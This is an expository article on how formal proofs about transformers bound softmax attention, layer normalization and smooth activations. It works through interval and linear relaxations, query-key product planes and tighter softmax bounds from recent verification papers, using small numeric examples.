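# Bounding softmax attention, layer normalization and smooth activations in proofs about transformers

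## What a proof about a transformer has to bound

Transformers are the neural network architecture behind most current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or, in small experiments, integers) and returns a list of numbers, called logits, one for each possible output token. Its answer is the token with the largest logit. After training, the weights are fixed, so the transformer is an ordinary mathematical function, and people can prove theorems about it. For instance, they can prove that it answers correctly on at least 95% of a stated set of inputs, or that no small change to a particular input flips its answer.

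Testing on a sample cannot establish either claim, since an input outside the sample may behave differently. A proof has to cover every input in the set. Unless the set is tiny, the proof has to handle many inputs at once, by replacing exact values inside the network with ranges that contain the values for all of those inputs. Most of a transformer consists of matrix multiplications by fixed weights, which are fairly easy to bound. Softmax attention, layer normalization, and smooth activation functions such as GELU are harder because they are nonlinear, and the ranges computed for their outputs tend to be wider than necessary. If the final range is too wide, the resulting theorem is true but too weak to be useful.

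### The theorem and the length of its proof

A template for theorems about a whole set of inputs comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Take a model $M$, a probability distribution $D$ over pairs of an input $t$ and its correct label $l$, and a scoring function $f$. The theorem then has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[\,f(l, M(t))\,] \;\ge\; b.$$

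In words, the expected score of this model is at least $b$. If $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $D$ makes every input equally likely, the left side is simply accuracy. The theorem concerns one specific set of weights. (Statistical learning theory has its own "generalization bounds", but those usually describe a training procedure and whatever models it tends to produce.)

The proof consists of a computation $C$, which takes the model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true expected score for any weights the architecture allows. Running $C$ on the actual weights gives the bound $b$. The argument is short compared with the weights, so the proof is about as long as the record of running $C$. Gross and colleagues measure this length by the number of floating-point operations and by how fast that number grows with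 the size of the model and its input. They measure tightness, or how close the bound is to the true score, as $b$ divided by the true score. A proof is compact if it is much shorter than a record of running the model on every input.

Gross and colleagues use Max-of-4 as a test task, in which the model reads four integers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. A brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs and counts the correct answers. The bound then equals the true accuracy, but they estimate that the proof takes about $2^{47}$ operations. For sequences of twenty integers, the same proof would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which they estimate is roughly $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. At the other extreme, the trivial proof gives the bound $b = 0$ without examining the weights. This bound is vacuous because every accuracy is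 at least 0. The interesting proofs lie between these extremes. One of theirs, which checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, certifies about 95% accuracy on Max-of-4 with about $2^{25}$ operations.

An intermediate proof groups inputs and tracks only some facts about each group. It must pessimise over the rest, which means assuming the worst possible value of whatever it does not track. Often the simplest way is a relaxation, which replaces the real set of cases with a larger but simpler set that contains all of them. The added impossible cases can lower $b$, but they cannot make the theorem false. Loose methods are therefore safe, but they can fail without any visible error, because the computation can finish and return a correct bound of zero.

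Gross and colleagues chose their groups by reverse-engineering the trained network, and they propose using the quality of the resulting proof to measure how well someone understands the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare several ways of explaining neural networks and judge compact proofs promising. Their assessment is not fully independent, since Jaburi contributed the text of one of the proofs in the 2024 paper. The mathematical argument in that paper uses real numbers, but the computation runs in floating point, and the paper leaves the proof that the difference is harmless to later work.

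### The nonlinear parts of a transformer block

A transformer keeps one vector per token, and these vectors together form what researchers call the residual stream. Each block updates the stream twice. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the update of block $k$ as

$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k),$$

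where the columns of $H$ are the token vectors. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. The equations are a simplification, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge, and among the things they omit is normalization. Most current models normalize the vectors just before each attention layer and each MLP, and once more before computing the logits; the original transformer normalized after each addition instead.

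**Softmax** sits inside attention. For a given token, the attention head computes a score $s_i$ for every position $i$ it may look at, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of one vector per position. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the weights, because it cancels between numerator and denominator, so the weights depend only on the differences between scores. In language models, a causal mask restricts the sum to the current and earlier positions, so it removes nothing at the last position, where the model predicts.

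Attention has two nonlinearities besides softmax. Each score is a product of two vectors (a "query" and a "key") that both depend on the input. The head then multiplies the attention weights by vectors that also depend on the input.

**LayerNorm** acts on a single token's vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates. It computes the mean and the variance across those coordinates,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2,$$

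and returns

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}} + \beta_i.$$

The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are trained weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $1/\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$ is the LayerNorm scale. It depends on every coordinate of $x$ and is the only part that is not linear in $x$. For example, the vector $(1, 2, 3, 6)$ has mean 3 and variance 3.5. If we ignore $\varepsilon$ and set the gain to 1 and the bias to 0, the scale is about 0.535 and the output is about $(-1.07, -0.53, 0, 1.60)$.

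**RMSNorm**, which many recent models use in its place, skips the centring and usually the bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

On the same vector it returns about $(0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70)$.

**Activation functions** sit in the MLP, between its two weight matrices, and act on one number at a time. The simplest is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which consists of two straight pieces. GELU is a smooth relative:

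$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Far from zero the two functions nearly agree. Near zero GELU curves, and it is not even monotone: it dips to about −0.17 near $z = -0.75$ before climbing. No stretch of it is exactly straight.

### Interval bounds and linear relaxations

General-purpose verification tools mostly rely on two ways of pushing a set of inputs through a network, and a network with one input is enough to show both. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

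$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

For negative $x$ the second term is zero and $y = x+1$, which runs from 0 to 1. For positive $x$ the two terms differ by 1. So $y$ always lies in $[0, 1]$.

Interval bounds record only a lower and an upper number for each quantity. Here $x+1$ lies in $[0, 2]$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies in $[0, 1]$. Subtracting gives a minimum of $0-1$ and a maximum of $2-0$, so the bound on $y$ is $[-1, 2]$, three times as wide as the true range. Reaching $-1$ would require $x = -1$ in the first term and $x = 1$ in the second, which is impossible, but the intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same $x$. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), intervals tend to widen as a network gets deeper because this dependency is missing.

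A linear relaxation keeps more. For each nonlinear step it finds one linear function that stays below and one that stays above, valid on the range that step can receive. Suppose the input $z$ to a ReLU lies in $[l, u]$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU is just $z$, and if $u \le 0$ it is just 0. Otherwise

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the example the first ReLU is exactly $x+1$ and the second lies between $\alpha x$ and $(x+1)/2$. Substituting gives

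$$\frac{x+1}{2} \;\le\; y \;\le\; x+1-\alpha x.$$

Both sides are still functions of $x$, so the two occurrences of $x$ can partly cancel. The lower bound is 0, which is exact. The upper bound depends on the slope. It is 2 when $\alpha = 0$, no better than with interval arithmetic, and exactly 1 when $\alpha = 1$, so some verifiers search over these slopes.

Standard bounding methods can miss the exact output range even on a very small network. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through a ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. Its true output ranges from −33 to about 18.9. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −56 to 32, and CROWN, a standard linear relaxation method, gives −42 to 24.3. The interval upper bound of 32 requires the two units of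 the first hidden layer to reach their maxima of 7 and 18 together, but the first maximum occurs only when the first input is 2, and the second only when it is −2. CROWN removes much of this looseness but not all of it, because it encloses each ReLU whose input may have either sign between two lines, and the gap between those lines loosens the bounds.

A verifier needs the range $[l, u]$ before it can draw a relaxation's lines, and it often gets that range from intervals, so loose bounds early in the network make the later lines looser too. Marzari and colleagues propose estimating the ranges by sampling, which tightens the result but holds only with high probability, so it does not give a proof in the sense used here. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) treats interval propagation as a special case of linear relaxation that gives even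 looser bounds but takes much less computation.

When the final range is too wide to settle the question, a verifier can split the problem into smaller ones and bound each separately. In the one-input example, cutting at $x = 0$ makes both ReLUs linear on each half, so the linear method becomes exact whatever the slope. Each split makes the proof longer, though, and on a finite input set, enough splits amount to checking every input by brute force.

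### Every input, or one input and its neighbours

Most work on verifying neural networks does not aim at accuracy over a whole input set. It aims at robustness around one input. Marzari and colleagues state the standard problem: given an input $x_0$ that the network classifies correctly, let $f(x)$ be the margin by which the correct class wins, and take all points whose coordinates each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$. The network is robust there if

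$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon} f(x) > 0.$$

The tools for this are mature enough to have an annual contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) covers 8 teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended benchmarks.

A local guarantee of this kind covers infinitely many points that are close together, most of which correspond to no real text, and doesn't apply to sentences outside that neighbourhood. A single point where the model fails makes the guarantee false. A global guarantee of the kind in the template covers inputs that may have nothing in common. It allows exceptions, because the proof counts any group of inputs it cannot handle as wrong, which lowers $b$. It therefore doesn't show whether the model is right on a particular input unless the proof certified that input's group.

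The building blocks still carry over, since a sound bound on softmax over a given range of scores is sound whether the range came from a small perturbation or from all 16.8 million sequences. But the range is wider when it covers all sequences, and a method that gives tight bounds on a narrow range can give useless ones on a wide range. Good results in the local setting are therefore weak evidence that a method will work for a global proof.

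Even local proofs are hard to scale to full-size language models. Ladner and Althoff wanted to certify how closely certain human-readable stand-in networks match the parts of GPT-2 they replace, for a given sentence and its rewordings. They represent the rewordings as a set containing, for each token, all mixtures of the embeddings of its synonyms. Current verifiers do not scale well enough to propagate this set through the whole model, and the sets that come out of attention layers and MLPs often become too conservative to be informative. Ladner and Althoff therefore build a new set at each layer from observed activations. Their guarantees apply to individual layers and do not yet combine into a guarantee about the whole model.

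### The Max-of-K model

The best-studied global case, the Max-of-4 models of Gross and colleagues, omits most of this. Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP, LayerNorm or bias terms. The vocabulary has 64 tokens, the sequence length is 4 and the vectors have width 32. The team trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is under 2.5% of the possible inputs. Accuracy over all inputs averaged 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 between seeds.

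Write $x$ for the input, with one row per position marking which token stands there, and $x_q$ for the last row (the query, from which the model predicts). $E$ holds the token embeddings and $P$ the position embeddings. $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ are the head's four weight matrices, $U$ turns a vector into logits, and $d = 32$. The logits are

$$M(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(x_qE+P_q)\,QK^{\top}(xE+P)^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\cdot (xE+P)\,VOU \;+\; (x_qE+P_q)\,U.$$

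The expression inside the softmax is the QK circuit, which sets the scores. The factor after it, $(xE+P)VOU$, is the OV circuit, which turns each attended token into a contribution to the logits. The last term is the direct path, which carries the final token to the logits without passing through the attention head. Because there are only 64 tokens and 4 positions, all three reduce to small tables that a proof can compute from the weights, and every remaining step except softmax is a table lookup or a sum.

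Gross and colleagues inspected those tables and found that the head in these models attends most to the largest token and copies it to the output. The averages over the 151 seeds are as follows.

| Part of the model | What it does | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| QK circuit | score rises with the size of the attended token | 1.236 per step |
| OV circuit | raises the logit of the attended token itself | other entries 21.68 lower |
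| Direct path | adds little | entries of about 2.54 |

A step of 1.236 in score multiplies the attention weight by $e^{1.236}$, about 3.44. The scores hardly depend on the query token: in the table of token-to-token scores, the strongest pattern outweighs the next by a factor of about 620. Position also matters little, since setting the position-dependent part of the scores to zero moved average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. When copying tokens up to about 6, the OV circuit does not reliably favour the attended token, but very few sequences consist only of such small numbers.

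With these averages, one can check an input by hand. The model is right when every logit difference, meaning a wrong output's logit minus the correct output's, is negative. For the sequence 10, 11, 12, 13, the weights on 13 and 12 are about 0.715 and 0.208, so attention contributes about $21.68 \times (0.208 - 0.715)$, or −11, to the logit difference for the wrong answer 12. The direct path, with entries around 2.54, can shift a difference by about 5, which is too little to make this one positive. For a sequence of three 12s and one 13, the 13 gets a weight of only 0.534 and the 12s share 0.466, so attention contributes only about −1.5, and the direct path could make the difference positive. Averages cannot settle such a case, so a proof has to use the particular model's actual table entries and cover every sequence without listing them all.

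The simplicity of the setting limits what the results mean for language models. Gross and colleagues leave models with MLPs or LayerNorm, on more complex tasks, to future work. Two years later, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a compact proof for a model with MLPs from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations at many layers into one shared list of features. On small story-writing models, the bound was informative for a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the full model.

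## What interval and linear bounds lose on softmax attention

A general-purpose verifier bounds an attention head's scores first, then their exponentials, then the division by the sum, and finally the weighted average of the value vectors. Separate ranges don't capture how these quantities depend on each other, and in attention they are strongly dependent. For example, all the scores share one query, and the weights always sum to one.

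### Products of queries and keys

Each attention score is a sum of products $qk$, one per coordinate of the query and key vectors, and both factors are uncertain. The graph of $qk$ is a saddle-shaped surface over two variables, so its linear bounds are planes, whereas lines are enough to bound ReLU.

Suppose $q$ lies in $[l_q, u_q]$ and $k$ in $[l_k, u_k]$. Then $q - l_q$ and $k - l_k$ are both at least zero, and so is their product. Expanding it gives a plane that never rises above the surface:

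$$qk \;\ge\; l_k q + l_q k - l_q l_k.$$

The same argument with distances to the upper ends gives a second lower plane and two upper ones:

$$qk \ge u_k q + u_q k - u_q u_k, \qquad qk \le u_k q + l_q k - l_q u_k, \qquad qk \le l_k q + u_q k - u_q l_k.$$

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the first lower plane and the first upper plane, and proves that no other choice leaves less volume between the plane and the surface. The second plane of each pair leaves the same volume, so the two are equally good by this criterion.

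A small example shows how much the planes improve on intervals. Let $x$ lie between −0.5 and 0.5, with $q = 1 + x$ and $k = 1 - x$. The product is $1 - x^2$, which ranges from 0.75 to 1. Both factors lie in $[0.5, 1.5]$, so interval arithmetic gives $[0.25, 2.25]$. The lower plane is $0.5q + 0.5k - 0.25$, and because $q + k = 2$, it equals 0.75 everywhere, which is the product's true minimum. The upper plane is $1.5q + 0.5k - 0.75 = 1.25 + x$, which reaches 1.75. The planes therefore give $[0.75, 1.75]$, which is half as wide as the interval bound but still four times as wide as the true range. A real attention score sums dozens of such products, and the excess width accumulates across them.

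### From scores to attention weights

If three scores are 2, 0 and 0, each uncertain by 0.5 in either direction, the most direct interval computation starts by bounding their exponentials. The first exponential lies between $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and $e^{2.5} \approx 12.18$, and the sum of all three lies between 5.69 and 15.48. Dividing these ranges puts the first weight between 0.29 and 2.14, although no weight can exceed 1. The range is too wide because the first score appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the computation allows for it being high in one and low in the other.

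Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_j}$ leaves only score differences:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ne j} e^{\,s_i-s_j}}.$$

This falls whenever a competing score rises and grows whenever $s_j$ rises. If each score $s_i$ lies in $[l_i, u_i]$, the extremes are therefore easy to find:

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ne j} e^{\,u_i-l_j}} \;\le\; w_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ne j} e^{\,l_i-u_j}}.$$

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls these constant bounds because they are single numbers rather than functions of the scores. In the example, the first weight has a lower bound of $1/(1 + 2e^{-1}) \approx 0.576$ and an upper bound of $1/(1 + 2e^{-3}) \approx 0.909$. The other two weights each have a lower bound of $1/(1 + e^{3} + e^{1}) \approx 0.042$ and an upper bound of $1/(1 + e^{1} + e^{-1}) \approx 0.245$.

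These bounds are exact for a single weight as long as the scores can vary independently, but usually they can't. Suppose the whole uncertainty of 0.5 comes from a change in the query that raises or lowers all three scores together. Then the weights do not change, and the first stays at 0.787. The score intervals are the same as before, however, so the bounds on that weight still run from 0.576 to 0.909. Wei and colleagues' version takes ranges for the differences $s_i - s_j$, so a verifier that can bound the differences directly avoids this loss.

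### Averaging the values with separate weight ranges

Now suppose the three positions have values −1, 1 and 1, and the proof needs the output, $-w_1 + w_2 + w_3$, to be negative. If each weight is bounded separately, the worst case has the first weight at its minimum and the others at their maxima, which gives $-0.576 + 0.245 + 0.245 \approx -0.087$. But those three weights sum to 1.066, and softmax weights must sum to one. The output is therefore $1 - 2w_1$, and its true worst case is $1 - 2 \times 0.576 \approx -0.152$.

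Both numbers are negative, so the proof works with either bound. If the uncertainty in each score grows from 0.5 to 0.6, the true worst case is still negative, at about −0.053, but the separate ranges give about +0.040 and the proof fails. Separate ranges can prove the statement up to an uncertainty of about 0.57, while the statement stays true up to about 0.65.

The loss also depends on whether a constant has been added to every value, which should make no difference. Adding 10 raises the true output by exactly 10, so its worst case becomes 9.848. With a separate range for each weight, the bound now uses all three weights at their maxima and comes to about 13.57, which is higher than any of the values being averaged (9, 11 and 11). It therefore helps to subtract a constant from the values before bounding anything.

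Another remedy is to require the weights to sum to one. With the values −1, 1 and 1, this recovers −0.152 exactly. According to Wei and colleagues, a 2021 verifier by Bonaert and colleagues enforces this constraint, but the one by Shi and colleagues does not.

Requiring the weights to sum to 1 does not always tighten the bound. If the values are changed to −1, 0 and 1, the worst case under separate ranges has weights of 0.576 on the first position and 0.245 on the third, for an output of about −0.331. The remaining 0.179 is within the second position's range, so these weights already satisfy the constraint. The true worst case is about −0.364, because the first weight falls to 0.576 only when the second score is high and the third weight reaches 0.245 only when the second score is low, so the two cannot happen together.

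In a real network the values are uncertain too, so a linear verifier needs planes for each product $w_i v_i$ as well.

### The linear bounds of 2020

Shi and colleagues describe their robustness verifier as the first for transformers. It bounds every stage with linear functions of the perturbed input. The exponential is convex, so over any range the straight line through its two endpoints (the chord) lies above it and any tangent lies below it. If the tangent point is more than 1 above the lower end of the range, the tangent line is negative there. The lower bound on the softmax denominator might then reach zero, which would leave the reciprocal unbounded. Shi and colleagues therefore keep the tangent point just under that limit. The reciprocal is also convex for positive inputs, so it too gets a chord and a tangent. Multiplying the exponential by the reciprocal requires a pair of bounding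 planes, and multiplying the resulting weight by a value requires another pair.

Shi and colleagues propagate the linear bounds forwards inside attention and backwards everywhere else. Working backwards from the output gives tighter bounds, but each position in attention depends on every other position, so the number of coefficient matrices grows with the square of the sentence length. On small Yelp models, the combined method took about 24 seconds, compared with 141 for the fully backward method, and the smallest certified radius fell only from 3.485 to 3.479.

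They tested the method on transformers with up to three layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, after removing the variance from LayerNorm to make the models easier to bound. They measured how far the vector of one word can move, in Euclidean distance, before the verifier can no longer guarantee that the classification stays the same. For comparison, they also searched the vocabulary for the closest word that actually changes the classification. The table gives averages over ten sentences.

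| Dataset | Layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to closest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Interval bounds are too loose to be useful here, even with one layer. Linear bounds certify between half and two thirds of the distance to the nearest harmful word in one-layer models, but in three-layer models that share drops to 7% on Yelp and 29% on SST, because the looseness accumulates from layer to layer. These percentages may understate how tight the bounds are, because the true safe radius also depends on points that correspond to no word and so may be smaller than the distance to the nearest harmful word. Shi and colleagues did not try BERT, a widely used pretrained language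 model, which they considered too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time.

### Bounds that keep the curve

Linearizing each stage separately can produce an upper bound that is worse than a constant. In the three-score example, the differences $s_2 - s_1$ and $s_3 - s_1$ both lie in $[-3, -1]$. To keep the tangents to the exponentials from going negative on this range, the linear method has to take them at −2, which makes them zero at −3. The lower bound on the denominator then falls to 1 when both differences are −3, so the upper bound on the first weight rises to 1 there, although the weight is 0.909. Wei and colleagues give this as one reason linear upper bounds on softmax are often loose, and the effect gets worse as the ranges widen.

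They put off straight lines for as long as possible. Write $S = 1 + \sum_{i \ne j} e^{s_i - s_j}$ for the denominator, so that $w_j = 1/S$. Let $\underline{w}$ and $\overline{w}$ be the constant bounds, and let $S_{\min} = 1/\overline{w}$ and $S_{\max} = 1/\underline{w}$. The first of their upper bounds, called exponential-reciprocal, keeps the exponentials as they are and replaces only the reciprocal by its chord:

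$$U^{\mathrm{ER}} = \overline{w}\,\frac{S_{\max}-S}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}} + \underline{w}\,\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}.$$

The second upper bound starts from the logarithm of the weight, which is $-\log S$. The function $\log S$ is called log-sum-exp and is convex in the scores. The resulting bound is the same interpolation with logarithms:

$$U^{\mathrm{LSE}} = \overline{w}\,\frac{\log S_{\max}-\log S}{\log S_{\max}-\log S_{\min}} + \underline{w}\,\frac{\log S-\log S_{\min}}{\log S_{\max}-\log S_{\min}}.$$

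Because the logarithm is concave, the second formula always gives at least as much weight to the smaller number $\underline{w}$. Wei and colleagues use this to prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one. They also prove that the exponential-reciprocal upper and lower bounds are at least as tight as the linear ones.

The exponential-reciprocal lower bound replaces each exponential in $S$ by its chord and takes the reciprocal. The log-sum-exp lower bound comes in two forms. One uses chords over the raw scores, and the other, marked with an asterisk below, uses chords over the differences from the score with the highest midpoint. With only two positions, a special log-sum-exp bound is provably at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal bound, because the former is a geometric mean of $\underline{w}$ and $\overline{w}$, the latter is a harmonic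 mean with the same coefficients, and a harmonic mean never exceeds a geometric one. There is no such theorem for three or more positions.

The table lists the value of each bound on the first weight at the centre of the example, where the scores are 2, 0 and 0 and the true weight is 0.787. Each bound has to hold over the whole range of scores.

| Bound on the first weight | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
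| Constant | 0.576 | 0.909 |
| Linear | 0.701 | 0.844 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.705 | 0.820 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.698 (0.705 for LSE*) | 0.804 |

The upper bound gets tighter with each row of the table, and log-sum-exp roughly halves the gap left by exponential-reciprocal. For the lower bound, the raw-score form of log-sum-exp is slightly looser than even the linear bound, and LSE* equals exponential-reciprocal because the first position has the highest midpoint.

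Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern on random inputs. When they bounded a small softmax weight over 16 positions, with scores uncertain by 1, the average gap of the linear upper bound was at least ten times that of the constant bound. With 128 positions, it was more than a hundred times as large. The gap of the log-sum-exp upper bound was consistently half that of the exponential-reciprocal one. When the scores were uncertain by only 0.2, the linear upper bound was reasonable and beat the constant one. Proofs over large input sets involve wide score ranges, where the linear bound is at its worst.

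Most verifiers accept only linear functions, so for attention Wei and colleagues used tangent planes to their curved bounds. This loses some tightness, but the method linearizes only once, at the end, instead of at every stage. On a mid-sized classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with pixels perturbed by 5/256 of their range, the old linear bounds certified 30.0% of 500 test images. The new bounds certified 62.4% (exponential-reciprocal), 69.2% (log-sum-exp) and 71.6% (LSE*). On the largest digit model, with a perturbation of 6/256, the rate rose from 1.6% to 11.6%. No single bound was best on every image.

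The gains on text were much smaller. On a movie-review classifier, all the methods tied at the smallest perturbation, and at the largest the best new bound certified 28.2% of reviews, up from 26.4%. These models are also a weak test of attention because each has only one attention layer, and the text model first compresses the review into two vectors, so its softmax weights only two positions.

Keeping the full curves instead of tangent planes requires a convex optimization solver. In a separate experiment, where the softmax produced a classifier's final probabilities, this change raised the average time per digit image from about 11 seconds to about 92, although Wei and colleagues used an untuned, off-the-shelf solver. They left tighter bounds on the products to future work.

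### Choosing between the planes

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, take up the products. Each product has two valid upper planes, $A$ and $B$, and the smaller of the two at each point is a tighter bound than either. But $\min(A, B)$ is not linear, and carrying both planes through every product would make the number of cases explode. They rewrite the minimum with a ReLU:

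$$\min(A,B) = A - \mathrm{ReLU}(A-B).$$

Replacing the ReLU by its usual lower line, with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, gives

$$qk \;\le\; (1-\alpha)A + \alpha B,$$

which is again a single plane. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the plane that Shi and colleagues use, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the other one. The lower planes work the same way. In the earlier example with $q = 1 + x$ and $k = 1 - x$, the two upper planes are $1.25 + x$ and $1.25 - x$. Each reaches 1.75, but with $\alpha = 1/2$ the two $x$ terms cancel and the bound is 1.25 everywhere. The true maximum is 1.

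The method, BuFFeT, has two versions. The one that needs less computation, r-BuFFeT, sets each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 by a rule taken from ReLU verification. It computes the range $[l, u]$ of $A - B$ and picks 0 if $|l|$ is larger than $|u|$ and 1 if it is smaller. If the range comes from separate intervals for $q$ and $k$, as in Liu and colleagues' formulas, then $u$ is always the product of the two interval widths and $l$ is always minus that product. In that case $|l| = |u|$, and the rule doesn't determine $\alpha$. So the rule as stated doesn't explain the gains reported for r-BuFFeT.

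The more computationally intensive version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts every $\alpha$ to raise the proved margin of the correct class, using the same kind of gradient-based optimizer that trains neural networks. It stops when the margin becomes positive. Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof's validity does not depend on how well the optimizer works.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten sentiment classifiers, five trained on SST and five on Yelp. Each group of five included transformers of one, two, three and six layers, with eight attention heads and width 512, plus TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. They ran 140 tasks on each model, each to find the largest certified change to one word's vector, measured by the sum of absolute coordinate changes. The baseline was Shi and colleagues' verifier.

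With one layer, the three methods certified similar radii. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified up to 1.8 times the baseline's radius and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT the largest gain was about 2.7 times. These figures are the best results across tasks, not averages. The paper plots the individual radii but doesn't tabulate them. r-BuFFeT did worse than the baseline on a few tasks, and o-BuFFeT did worse on one.

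The average times to find a radius on SST were as follows.

| Model | Baseline | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.77 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 101.72 s |
| 6 layers | 11.38 s | 12.57 s | 973.50 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 s | 5.27 s | 281.07 s |

Across both datasets, o-BuFFeT took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long as the baseline, but it gives useful results on models twice as deep as the deepest that Shi and colleagues tried. These models, with six layers of width 512, are still tiny for language models, and the standard models in these tests also use normalization without the variance.

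A smaller experiment compares tighter bounds on the products with tighter bounds on softmax. On the three-layer SST model with a fixed perturbation, Wei and colleagues' log-sum-exp bound raised the proved margin by 1.18% over the baseline on average, o-BuFFeT raised it by 0.46%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%. The gains nearly add up, as expected if the methods remove different errors. They are small, and suggest that the softmax relaxation matters at least as much as the products at this depth. The comparison may be unfair to o-BuFFeT, which ran for only 100 optimization steps. In one run plotted by Liu and colleagues, which started from random slopes, it needed about 600 steps to overtake the baseline.

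### The best possible bound from score ranges

All the softmax bounds so far treat each weight separately and bring in the values afterwards. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, instead find the exact worst case of the weighted average when each score has its own range and the values are fixed. A short calculation shows why this is feasible. If $o$ is the output, then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_i} = w_i\,(v_i - o),$$

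so raising a score pulls the average towards that position's value. To make $o$ as large as possible, every score whose value exceeds $o$ should be at its upper limit, and every score whose value is below $o$ at its lower limit. Once the values are in order, the only open question is where to put the dividing line, so there are only about as many candidates as positions. With the values −1, 0 and 1 from earlier, the worst output is negative, so the second position belongs with the third, at the top of its range. That gives the true worst case of −0.364, which the sum-to-one constraint had missed.

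Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method that uses only the score ranges can do better. Their method improved certified rates on image classifiers with attention when built into a CROWN-type verifier. They report that it matched or beat verifiers that optimize their slopes or split the problem into cases, with a fraction of the computation.

Their optimality result also shows where better softmax bounds stop helping. In the Max-of-4 models, the score rises by about 1.236 for each step in token size, so the score at each position varies by about 78 over all inputs. With ranges that wide, any position could receive nearly all of the attention, whatever its value, so the exact worst case puts nearly all of it on the most harmful value. No relaxation of softmax can rule this out, because a score range covering all 64 tokens omits the fact that the highest-scoring position holds the largest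 token.

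## Using token order to check fewer cases

In the Max-of-4 models, attention scores rise steadily with token size, whatever the last token is. As a result, a token well below the maximum gets so little attention that its identity barely affects the answer. A proof can therefore treat all such tokens together.

The 95% proof by Gross and colleagues is called cubic because it checks every combination of the maximum token, the last token and one other (the "third token" below). These combinations are enough because, as Gross and colleagues prove, a mixture of several lower tokens never does more harm than repeating the most harmful one of them. The slide deck *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability* counts 1,048,576 sequences for the cubic proof and about 65,536 for a "sub-cubic" proof, which does not list every combination of the three tokens.

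### Grouping tokens by distance from the maximum

The sub-cubic proof fixes a gap $g$ and groups together all tokens at least $g$ below the maximum. It then assumes worst-case behavior from the OV circuit on tokens in that group.

In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, a small gap between the maximum and the other tokens can be enough. When the head attends only to the maximum, the correct logit is usually at least 7 above the nearest wrong one. Attending only to some other token can typically favour a wrong logit by about 43. But a token one step below the maximum gets only about a third of the maximum's attention, which reduces the 43 to about 13. The effect falls to 3.7 at two steps, 1.1 at three and 0.3 at four. If we ignore the direct path, a single competing token is therefore harmless from two steps down. Three copies are harmless only from three steps down,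 because their combined effect at two steps is about 11.

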